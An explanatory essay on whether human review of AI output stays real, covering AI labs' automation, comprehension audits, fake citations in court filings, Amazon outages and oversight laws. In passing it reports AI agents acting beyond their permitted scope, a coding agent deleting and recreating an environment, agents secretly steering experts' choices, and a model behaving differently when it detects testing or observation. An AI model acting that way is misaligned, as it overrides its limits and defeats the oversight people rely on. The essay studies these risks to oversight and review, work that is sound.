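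Anthropic seems to be moving away from having people read everything. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption and wrote that the company was "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, development at step 3 is automated, and people deal only with exceptions. The safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself. Cherny's post is one employee's summary, and the teams that train new models may have stricter rules.

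The volume of work makes careful reading difficult. Code commits per engineer at Anthropic rose about 5.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026. If an engineer used to spend four hours a week reviewing colleagues' commits, she would now need more than twenty to give each one the same attention. Inc. Russia reports Anthropic's estimate that even a non-technical employee would need half of her working time to read everything her agents produce.

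Those who do read the code may not judge it independently. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI warn that reviewers tend to accept an agent's own explanation of its code, according to Help Net Security. Over time, agents also write many of the tests and documents that reviewers use to decide what looks normal, so the tests can miss the same problems the agents miss. The researchers studied an imaginary company pieced together from public documents, so they can show how review might fail but not how often it does.

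### What employees say

Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that human review would become the bottleneck in AI development if people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it. One employee described days when everything broke and added, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Two OpenAI researchers have gone further. Daniel Selsam wrote in a personal statement on AI risk that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models carry out, and that he barely looked at raw code. A researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, read the output of another. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

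Two people can't speak for a whole company, and someone who writes a statement about AI risk is more likely than his colleagues to be worried. But in an official document released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic made a similar admission that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Accepting code this way is nominal review, although the word "may" leaves open how often it happens.

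Selsam's phrase also combines the two explanations for a decline in review. People lose the *ability* to review when agents produce more than they can read, and competition discourages companies from slowing the agents down. They lose the *will* when they start relying on the model's account of the work, which is closer to Borretti's willing deference. If both are happening, giving reviewers more time would solve only part of the problem.

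Pistillo and colleagues emphasise the pressure for speed. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. By Amdahl's law, removing the wait could make a session up to five times faster. The real gain would probably be much smaller, because employees run many sessions at once. The waiting also shows that agents still depend on people for instructions or decisions.

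Hiring fewer junior employees could gradually make review harder. Financial Express reports that the share of junior employees among Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27 percent to 9 percent. Around a third of the machine learning managers in a company survey said they were hiring less because of AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warned that such cuts would eventually make experienced reviewers scarce. Anthropic can hire experienced people from elsewhere for now, but the whole industry can't do that indefinitely.

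### Decisions that people still make

People at these companies have kept more control over decisions than over code. Senior staff and safety committees still make major decisions, such as whether to release a model, and people still set the broad direction of research. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes Anthropic saying that Claude is "not operating fully autonomously for any measured subset" of the company's AI R&D.

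Outside evidence supports this. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. According to Globaia, METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping people, and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But Pistillo and colleagues note that most of the decisive evidence in METR's assessment was redacted, so other researchers can't check it.

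Narayanan and Kapoor expected a similar division of labour, in which people specify the work and control the result. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic's staff expect strategic work to grow from 20 percent of their jobs to 90 percent.

But an executive can have the final say without forming her own opinion. Agents now summarise and analyse safety test results, so an executive who approves a model may see only what the agents selected. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which experts made research decisions with the help of agents that had secret instructions to favour one option. The experts chose that option 86 percent of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence. Still, the result is a good reason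 to test whether executives can reject a bad recommendation.

In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic says it is considering a rule that people must review and approve certain decisions, but it hasn't said which ones. Without a list, outsiders could hardly tell if the company started delegating those decisions to AI.

Pistillo and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that the companies expect Handoff to be complete between 2027 and 2028. Their sources are forecasts and goals for what AI will be able to do, but by their own definition, Handoff is complete only when agents also have the authority to make decisions. A company could have a fully capable AI researcher in 2028 and still require a person to approve each new model. Competition would give the company a reason to drop that requirement, but doing so would save far less time than no longer reading millions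 of lines of code, because it releases only a few models a year.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues want companies to stop work that their staff can't explain. They cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults, and on average they weren't significantly faster. If people lose these skills as they use agents, their approval of the agents' work will gradually mean less.

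In a *comprehension audit*, independent experts choose a piece of research, such as a change in how the company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it. They count all work done for the same purpose as one piece of research, even if it took hundreds of agent runs. The auditors first study the code, the results and the records of past decisions without telling the team. They then call a meeting on short notice, so that the team has no time to learn what it should already have known.

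The meeting lasts about ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions. For every important aspect of the design, the code and the research process, at least one person must be able to explain what the team did and why. For the findings, reasonable familiarity is enough. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because researchers don't understand that well enough.

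The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause every release that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team has closed the gap. If a department fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal, and managers may not punish individuals for a failed audit.

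The auditors can check only a small sample. If a share *q* of all pieces of work would fail and the auditors pick *n* of them at random, the probability that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

A 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 audits if *q* = 25 percent and 90 if *q* = 5 percent. But most failures would still be missed. If a company completed 1,000 pieces of work in a quarter and 250 would fail, 17 random audits would find about four of them. Comprehension audits can therefore warn a company that its staff are losing track of the work, but they can't replace reviewing each piece.

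The audits themselves would take little time. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial with 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, or about 45 and 7 hours per audit. These figures exclude training the auditors and giving them access. The company would lose more time by pausing releases and by having staff keep up with their agents. If Selsam's description is typical, many teams would have to slow down a great deal.

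Bodkin and colleagues discuss several objections. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may go easy on it, so they recommend independent oversight and, ideally, auditors whom the company doesn't choose. Staff may cram or secretly use AI, so the method gives them little notice and allows follow-up questions. Few people have the expertise to question these teams, and nobody has yet tried the method. Companies may also weaken the audits to keep up with rivals. Bodkin and colleagues reply that a company gains from understanding its own systems, but concede that the best protection would be a legal requirement that applies to all competitors.

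Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, which would give auditors the access they need. But neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.

A team could also pass an audit but miss a serious error, because people can understand a design well without noticing one bad line in the code. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting errors, such as a code change with a hidden back door, to measure the detection rate directly. A company would count how many got past both the AI monitors and the people, and do the same with flawed proposals for major decisions. American airports already test their screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens. Apollo Research might well get some of this work, so it has a financial interest in the idea.

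### Planning for deference

In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), published on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, Josh Clymer assumes that developers will at some point hand even safety research to AI agents. He asks what developers should establish first, and answers that the agents should be at least as capable and trustworthy as the people they would replace.

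Comparing AI with human researchers is more realistic than asking for perfect safety, since humans also make mistakes and sometimes act dishonestly. But the comparison can mislead when a company runs thousands of copies of one model, because a fault in the model could affect every project at once, while a dishonest researcher can corrupt only a few.

Capability is much easier to test than trustworthiness. A company could give agents old research questions and compare their answers with what its researchers later found. But an agent that intended to deceive its developers would have a reason to behave well during tests. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half of the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard tests also failed to distinguish ordinary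 models from "Hacker-Opus", which Anthropic had trained to be misaligned. If the tests can't identify a model known to be untrustworthy, a good result is weak evidence that another model can be trusted.

Monitoring could make up for some of this uncertainty, but it also gets more expensive as agents improve. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) quote Google as expecting to need "increasingly costly measures" to contain and oversee its internal agents.

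Clymer's approach and comprehension audits differ mainly in what would justify going ahead. Bodkin and colleagues would require people to understand the work until a company could make a strong case that AI was safe without human oversight. Clymer expects people to give up that understanding eventually and wants evidence about the agents to replace it. If roon's account is accurate, some OpenAI researchers have started relying on one copy of a model to read another's work before anyone has produced that evidence.

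## Do costly mistakes bring human review back?

Lee argued that costly mistakes correct deference to AI. The record up to late 2026 partly supports him. Courts and law firms have responded to AI-invented citations by insisting that lawyers check what they cite. But courts keep finding more invented citations, and nobody knows whether a lawyer who uses AI is now less likely to file one. In other industries, companies may respond to a failure by restricting access or adding automated monitoring, which could make them safer without more human review.

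### What has to happen after a mistake

Suppose the manufacturer approves an AI's factory plan unread, and the drainage is wrong. For the flooding to bring review back, somebody has to notice it and trace it to the missing review instead of blaming the weather or the contractor. The people who skipped the review have to bear the cost, or they will have little reason to change. The company, or at least its industry, has to survive the loss. And managers must still insist on review two years later, when the next plan is late and memory of the flood has faded.

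Institutional feedback can fail at any of these points. If people notice half of all serious mistakes, trace half of those to missing review, and hold whoever skipped the review responsible for half of those, only one serious mistake in eight gives that person a reason to change.

People can also learn from experience to review less. In the comments on his Understanding AI article, Lee wrote that people become comfortable delegating a decision, through trial and error, once the stakes are low enough or the AI is reliable enough. This is often sensible, but if one skipped review in a thousand leads to a traceable loss, a manager sees 999 apparent successes before the failure.

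### How many fake citations do courts find?

Lee's own example was the legal profession. The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023. Two New York lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such cases kept by the French lawyer Charlotin.

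The software developer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would keep lawyers from making similar mistakes. Two years later, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

Charlotin adds a case to his database if a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually a fake citation. With a few exceptions, he leaves out allegations, and he does not try to track every false citation. His page lists a French headline that put the total at 160 on 1 July 2025. Later totals come from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026), the database and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

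| Date | Cases worldwide | Average added per day since the previous date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 3.0 | Bloomberg Government |
| 27 March 2026 | 1,174 | 5.3 | Los Angeles Times |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.5 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 | Vaquill |

The pace rose in early 2026 and then levelled off at about five cases a day. That is only weak evidence that the problem has stopped growing, because people send cases to Charlotin and he may add a decision months after a court issued it.

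In October, Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in the database, 885 of which involved people representing themselves. Someone who goes to court only once has little chance to learn from the profession's mistakes, so lawyers are a better test of Lee's claim. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by early October. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 2.2 times as many as 2025.

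### Has the error rate fallen?

A growing count does not mean that lawyers are becoming more careless, because

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share of those that a court writes about.

Suppose lawyers filed twice as many AI-assisted documents in 2026 as in 2025, and courts became 50 percent more likely to write about an invented citation. If lawyers were just as careless as before, recorded cases would have tripled. They rose only 2.2-fold, so the share of filings with invented material would have fallen by about a quarter. But if neither AI use nor detection had grown, that share would have more than doubled. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth because, as Vaquill points out, there is no count of AI-assisted filings that went unchallenged.

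A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that AI research tools made for lawyers hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 percent. These rates suggest that lawyers have a lot to check, but they don't measure how often lawyers check it.

Some invented citations also get past both the opposing lawyers and the judge. In a California dispute over custody of a Labrador called Kyra, one side's lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm did not notice and cited the same cases in its own filings, including a draft order that a judge signed. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, told the Los Angeles Times that there may be thousands of cases that nobody has noticed.

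Whether mistakes bring back human review also depends on the type of error. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors. In 53 percent, the cited case did not exist, and in 20 percent the quotation was false. Software can find most of these by searching a legal database, and Charlotin has built a tool for this. Another 26 percent misdescribed a real case, and someone usually has to read the case and understand the argument to find such an error. If courts and law firms adopt automatic citation checks, the number of invented cases could fall sharply without lawyers reading any more than they do now.

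### What does a fake citation cost a lawyer?

Some courts have made the duty to check AI output more explicit. Connecticut's state judges now require everyone who files a document to verify any citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI produced, and they threaten to end the case of anyone who doesn't, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Another state's rules require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The American Bar Association has told managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI. However, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered but rejected a certification rule for AI.

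The usual penalty is small. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found that 158, or about 27 percent, had a dollar figure above $1. The median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. A separate field in the database marks a professional sanction in 116 entries. Some judges only give a reminder. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which a dissenting judge found an "astonishing number" of wrong and even hallucinated citations and wanted sanctions, but the majority only told the lawyer to take care.

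A rough calculation shows how little these fines deter. Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to check a brief and could bill $300 an hour for other work, so checking costs her $900. If she skips it, there is a 10 percent chance that the brief contains a fake citation, and the court notices half of the fakes. With a 27 percent chance of paying $3,000 when it does, her expected payment is

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.27 × $3,000 ≈ $40.

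The check would pay for itself only if a fake that the court notices cost her at least $18,000 on average. A well-known firm could easily lose that much from a single unhappy client, but a lawyer whose clients never read court orders might lose less.

A sanction in one court can hurt a lawyer's reputation in others. AEI, a think tank, describes a judge who was considering whether to let an out-of-state lawyer appear in a case. The judge noted that a federal court in Wyoming had sanctioned the lawyer in 2025 over eight invented cases, and wrote that the lawyer had not shown he had learned from it.

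Courts can also make the offender pay the people who found the error. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026, a federal judge in New York who had already imposed case-ending sanctions ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use. Such awards give lawyers more reason to check an opponent's citations, and few other professions have an equivalent.

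Other decisions weaken the incentive to check. Several courts have said that they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the error promptly. This is reasonable, since a quick admission limits the damage, but it also makes skipping the check less risky for anyone who is ready to apologise. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a case in which a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. The third said that he had received the brief at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors. Sparing him may have been fair, but he seems to have given the brief only nominal review, and he paid no fine.

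### A warning that did not change the next draft

A specific warning about errors does not always bring review back. A Louisiana lawyer's clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a motion. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer had treated the clerk's findings as errors for the AI to fix, not as a reason to distrust the rest of the document.

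Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms, had much stronger safeguards. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court that misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026) reports that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors.

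The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the firm's letter to the judge. Before lawyers could use generative AI, they had to complete two training modules, which described the penalties in earlier cases and told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to check every citation independently. The firm wrote that its staff had not followed the AI policy. A separate citation review also missed the invented citations and some other errors that were at least partly manual.

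On paper, the firm had learned from other lawyers' mistakes, but it did not apply the lesson under the pressure of an emergency motion. According to its letter, someone skipped the check that the AI policy required, and a separate citation review missed the errors. More training might help with the first failure, but the second is harder to fix because the reviewers were supposed to be looking for exactly this kind of mistake. The firm did not disclose who was responsible or whether it had disciplined anyone.

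*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, goes too far in treating the case as conclusive proof that no human review can catch confident AI errors. One filing cannot show how often review fails, and part of the required review apparently never took place. The errors also came to light because lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller, checked the motion. That firm had been caught with AI errors of its own the year before, which may have made its lawyers more alert, although it later missed such errors in a filing by lawyers on its own side.

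AI errors also appear in courts' own orders. On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose clerk had used AI to draft an order. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the order cited a decision that did not exist and attributed declarations to fictitious people. The penalty came from a higher court, and it is more memorable for a judge than a small fine is for a lawyer.

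Lee made the modest claim that the profession was not moving towards automatically filing AI output without a lawyer's review. That still seems right as a description of professional norms. Judges, bar associations and firms all treat unreviewed filing as misconduct, the lawyers they catch usually apologise, and a few hundred cases a year is a tiny fraction of what American lawyers file. But Lee also wrote that the profession had "learned" to double-check, and the evidence for this is much weaker. An unknown number of lawyers know the rule and do not follow it, and Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and courses.

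### Amazon's outages

The reader who argued with Lee about deference granted that feedback might already be working outside the professions, because companies were beginning to see how much badly built code AI had left them. Amazon is a good test because it sells AI coding tools, its own engineers use them, and it loses sales immediately when its online store goes down.

In early March 2026, Amazon's website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. It was one of four serious incidents that week, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). A briefing note for an internal meeting on 10 March described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. The Financial Times also reported that someone deleted a reference to these changes before the meeting.

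According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change. Amazon already had ordinary code review, so this would have added another human check within days of a costly failure. That looks like the response Lee would predict.

Amazon disputes nearly all of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements were false. In the incident that involved AI, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that a spokesperson also told Fortune that junior engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. But Roytburg cites internal documents, obtained by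 CNBC, in which the senior vice president in charge promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon may have added some checks but never adopted the general rule. The public evidence does not settle whether it did, so the reported sign-off rule is weak support for Lee.

The two sides had already disagreed about a failure in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (SoylentNews carries the text). This interrupted a cost calculator for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, Amazon acknowledged a limited disruption but blamed an engineer's mistake in setting access permissions, which it said could have happened with any tool.

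Everyone noticed the March outage at once, and Amazon could easily survive it, but the cause was hard to trace. When an engineer follows an AI's bad advice, the mistake is a human error, an AI error and arguably a documentation error, and each suggests a different remedy. Amazon could require a second person to review the change, keep AI tools away from old wikis, or limit how much damage any one engineer can do. In its public account, Amazon emphasises the last of these, blaming its systems for letting one team's error spread too far. That may well be the best fix, but it doesn't bring back human review. Amazon also sells AI tools and wants its staff to use them, so it has a reason to prefer explanations that don't involve AI.

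Staffing could also limit any return to review. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and several engineers told the Financial Times that they had more urgent incidents to deal with as a result. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that Amazon disputes the connection. Either way, a smaller workforce has less time to follow a rule that sends every AI-assisted change to a senior engineer.

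Later statements from Amazon point away from having people approve every step. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that the company's top security engineer argued in June 2026 that human-in-the-loop oversight breaks down under repetition because people are inconsistent. In October, Amazon published a memo to its engineers with new guidelines for their role, which Terkowitz (2026) introduces in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo predicts that AI will be at the centre of software engineering. It recommends judging engineers by long-term outcomes but concedes that these can be delayed, hard to measure and hard to separate from other trends. Institutions have the same problem when they try to learn from mistakes, because a manager who cannot tell which practice caused a bad outcome does not know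 which one to change.

A week later, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that an AWS team had taken an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. The March outages evidently did not make the whole company slow down, though the quick release doesn't show that the team skipped review.

Amazon may not be unusual in this. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes New Relic's survey of American technology companies. Most teams said they often release AI-written code without checking it line by line. A large majority of the organisations had suffered at least one failure tied to AI code in the previous six months, and some experienced engineers spent up to a third of their week on repairs. Yet adoption kept rising, and none of the organisations had banned AI-written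 code. Almost all the leaders wanted more monitoring of running software, but New Relic sells such monitoring, so the survey probably overstates the case for it. If the answers are roughly accurate, these companies have decided that repairs cost less than careful reading. Public projects on GitHub, by contrast, seem to have begun reviewing more of their agents' code.

### The AI developers' pauses

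In the summer of 2026, AI agents at leading developers acted outside their permitted scope. The developers responded with pauses, additional monitoring and a decision to shelve a release. The incidents changed what the companies did, at least for a time, even though a delay of a few weeks matters in this industry.

A pause gives people time to examine what their agents have done, but engineers can also spend that time building a better automatic monitor. The pause has increased human review only if, once work resumes, people read a larger share of what the agents produce or find more of the errors in it. The companies' monitoring figures are not enough to determine whether either has happened.

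There are practical reasons to expect costly mistakes to lead to more monitoring than human reading. OpenAI's delay in stopping the run it disclosed in September shows the need for a faster way to stop agents, perhaps an automatic one. Closer reading of finished code would not have helped. At Anthropic, an incident could lead managers to have people check the riskiest work, such as changes to the monitors themselves, but reading every transcript would still be too expensive.

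### Losses that come too rarely, too late or to someone else

Fake citations are close to an ideal case for institutional feedback because they are common, an opponent can find them within days, and a judge can penalize the person who signed the filing. Mistakes in many other kinds of work lack one or more of these features.

Take a firm that saves $400,000 a year by skipping review and thereby accepts a 2 percent chance each year of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so skipping is a bad bet. But the chance that ten years pass without the loss is

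0.98^10 ≈ 82 percent.

Most firms that make this bet will therefore see good results for a decade, and their competitors may copy them. An industry can learn faster than a single firm, because among 100 such firms about two will suffer the loss each year. But the others can learn from those losses only if the unlucky firms explain publicly what went wrong. Sullivan & Cromwell had to explain itself to a judge, while Amazon could describe its outages largely as it wished. And if the firms all rely on the same AI model, one flaw could hit many of them in the same year, before any can learn from another.

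Delay is another problem, because the people responsible for a mistake may be gone before it is proved. The Post Office's accusers took about twenty years to win in court, and by then many of the people who made the original decisions would have moved on. With AI, delay also makes the lesson look out of date. If a drainage fault from 2026 floods a factory in 2036, the vendor will be selling a newer model, and its salespeople can truthfully say that the old one is no longer in use. To bring review back, managers would have to conclude that the lack of review was also at fault, not just the old software.

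Feedback is weakest when the harm falls on outsiders who cannot trace it. A litigant who loses time to an opponent's fake citation has a lawyer, a copy of the brief and a judge who can order the other side to pay. But when an insurer wrongly turns down a family on an AI's advice, the family will rarely find out that nobody read the recommendation. The insurer keeps the money it saved on review and may never learn of its mistake.

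## Can law and liability keep human review in place, and keep it real?

Law can keep a person involved when an organisation refuses someone a loan, denies a medical claim or fires a worker, and several laws now require this. They do much less to ensure that the person has the time and knowledge to find errors. The EU's AI Act comes closest to doing so, but its main duties won't apply until December 2027. Lawsuits and insurance could give firms a reason to pay for careful review, but there is little evidence so far that they do.

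A legislature can require a person to approve the manufacturer's factory plan, a court can make the firm pay for harm, and a profession or supervisor can discipline whoever approved the plan. American states generally require a licensed engineer to seal such plans, and she may seal only work she has closely supervised. If she seals an AI's plan without reading it, she could lose her licence, and neighbours whose homes flood could sue. An inspector can see her seal before construction starts but can't easily tell whether she read the plan, and a court could look into that, but probably only after a flood.

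### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret or reject its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

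The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, such as from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But if legislators consider the second check disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for police and border control, where a false match can do great harm.

These duties describe something close to effective review, but they set no minimum time per case or required detection rate. Bodkin and colleagues note that Article 14 is also vague about how much an overseer must understand. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty on automation bias falls on the provider, although much of the bias comes from workload and other conditions that the user organisation controls. Awareness of the bias may not help much anyway, since the physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate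 AI output critically and still did worse when given flawed advice.

Some companies seem to be preparing for human review in name only. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart can show who is responsible for a decision, but not whether that person could find a mistake in it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation left the core of Article 14 in place.

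Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that buys a hiring tool in mid-2027 could therefore use it for years without the Article 14 duties applying. Public authorities using such systems have until August 2030 to comply.

The Act also leaves out much of the work this debate is about. A consultant's report or a change to payment software does not count as high-risk just because a mistake would be expensive.

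### When is a decision "solely" automated?

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exception rests on a contract or the person's agreement, they can still demand that a human intervene.

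The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score for how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, had not made the decision.

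This ruling is probably the best precedent for checking whether a person who signed off on a decision actually reviewed it, because the presence of a person at the bank did not settle the question. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The ruling leaves open how much a loan officer must do before a score stops being decisive. A bank could respond by giving its officers more discretion, or by telling them to record two other reasons for every refusal.

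Legislators can also loosen such rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make it clearer that companies may automate decisions that a contract requires, even if a person could have made them. That proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can contest them and ask for human intervention, but it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

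### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna shows how little a required review can involve. In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica described a Cigna system called PxDx, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna would pay for. If they did not match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject a whole batch without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

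Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx used simple sorting technology, not AI, and helped doctors get paid faster for common, relatively cheap procedures. It also said that PxDx checked claims only after treatment, so nobody was refused care. The point about AI is fair, and PxDx is better evidence about nominal review than about deference to AI. But a patient may have to pay for the treatment herself if Cigna rejects the claim afterward. Some of the denials may have been correct, but a doctor can't know which ones without opening the files.

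Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, partly because under their insurance plans a medical director was supposed to decide whether care was necessary. The judge assumed the allegations were true for the purposes of this ruling, so it did not establish that Cigna had done anything wrong or owed anyone money.

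A month earlier, a federal judge in Minnesota had made a similar ruling about UnitedHealth. Patients alleged that the company used an algorithm to cut off post-hospital care, and the judge let their contract claims proceed because the plan documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. In both cases, the lawsuit went forward partly because the insurer had promised that people would decide. An insurer could avoid this kind of liability by removing the promise from its plans, unless a statute requires a person to decide.

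### California's rules on coverage and firing

*California SB 1120* (2024), as published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny or change a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The law, which took effect in January 2025, bars software from making these denials and requires the professional to consider the patient's own history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Insurers that break it may face civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

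Earlier law provided for licensed clinicians to make these decisions, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and licensed doctors had signed Cigna's denials. The duty to consider the individual patient is therefore a more important addition than the requirement for a professional, because a doctor can hardly consider a patient's case in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum time, so regulators would have to examine insurers' records to check whether doctors comply. It also doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work, because federal law exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

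The law restricts denials but lets software approve claims. This seems sensible, because an insurer loses money when it wrongly approves a claim and saves money when it wrongly denies one, so it has its own reasons to check approvals.

On 30 September 2026 California also limited the use of AI in firing and discipline. Under SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer checks the personnel file and finds the employee was on protected leave, the reviewer must not let the employer use the result.

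Under California's law, the reviewer may corroborate the result with the same data the system used, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. That could catch a calculation error but not a mistake in the time records themselves. A stricter earlier draft required an independent investigation whenever a system's output even assisted in the decision, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final law also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, so an employer can avoid the duty by arguing that the system was only one factor among many.

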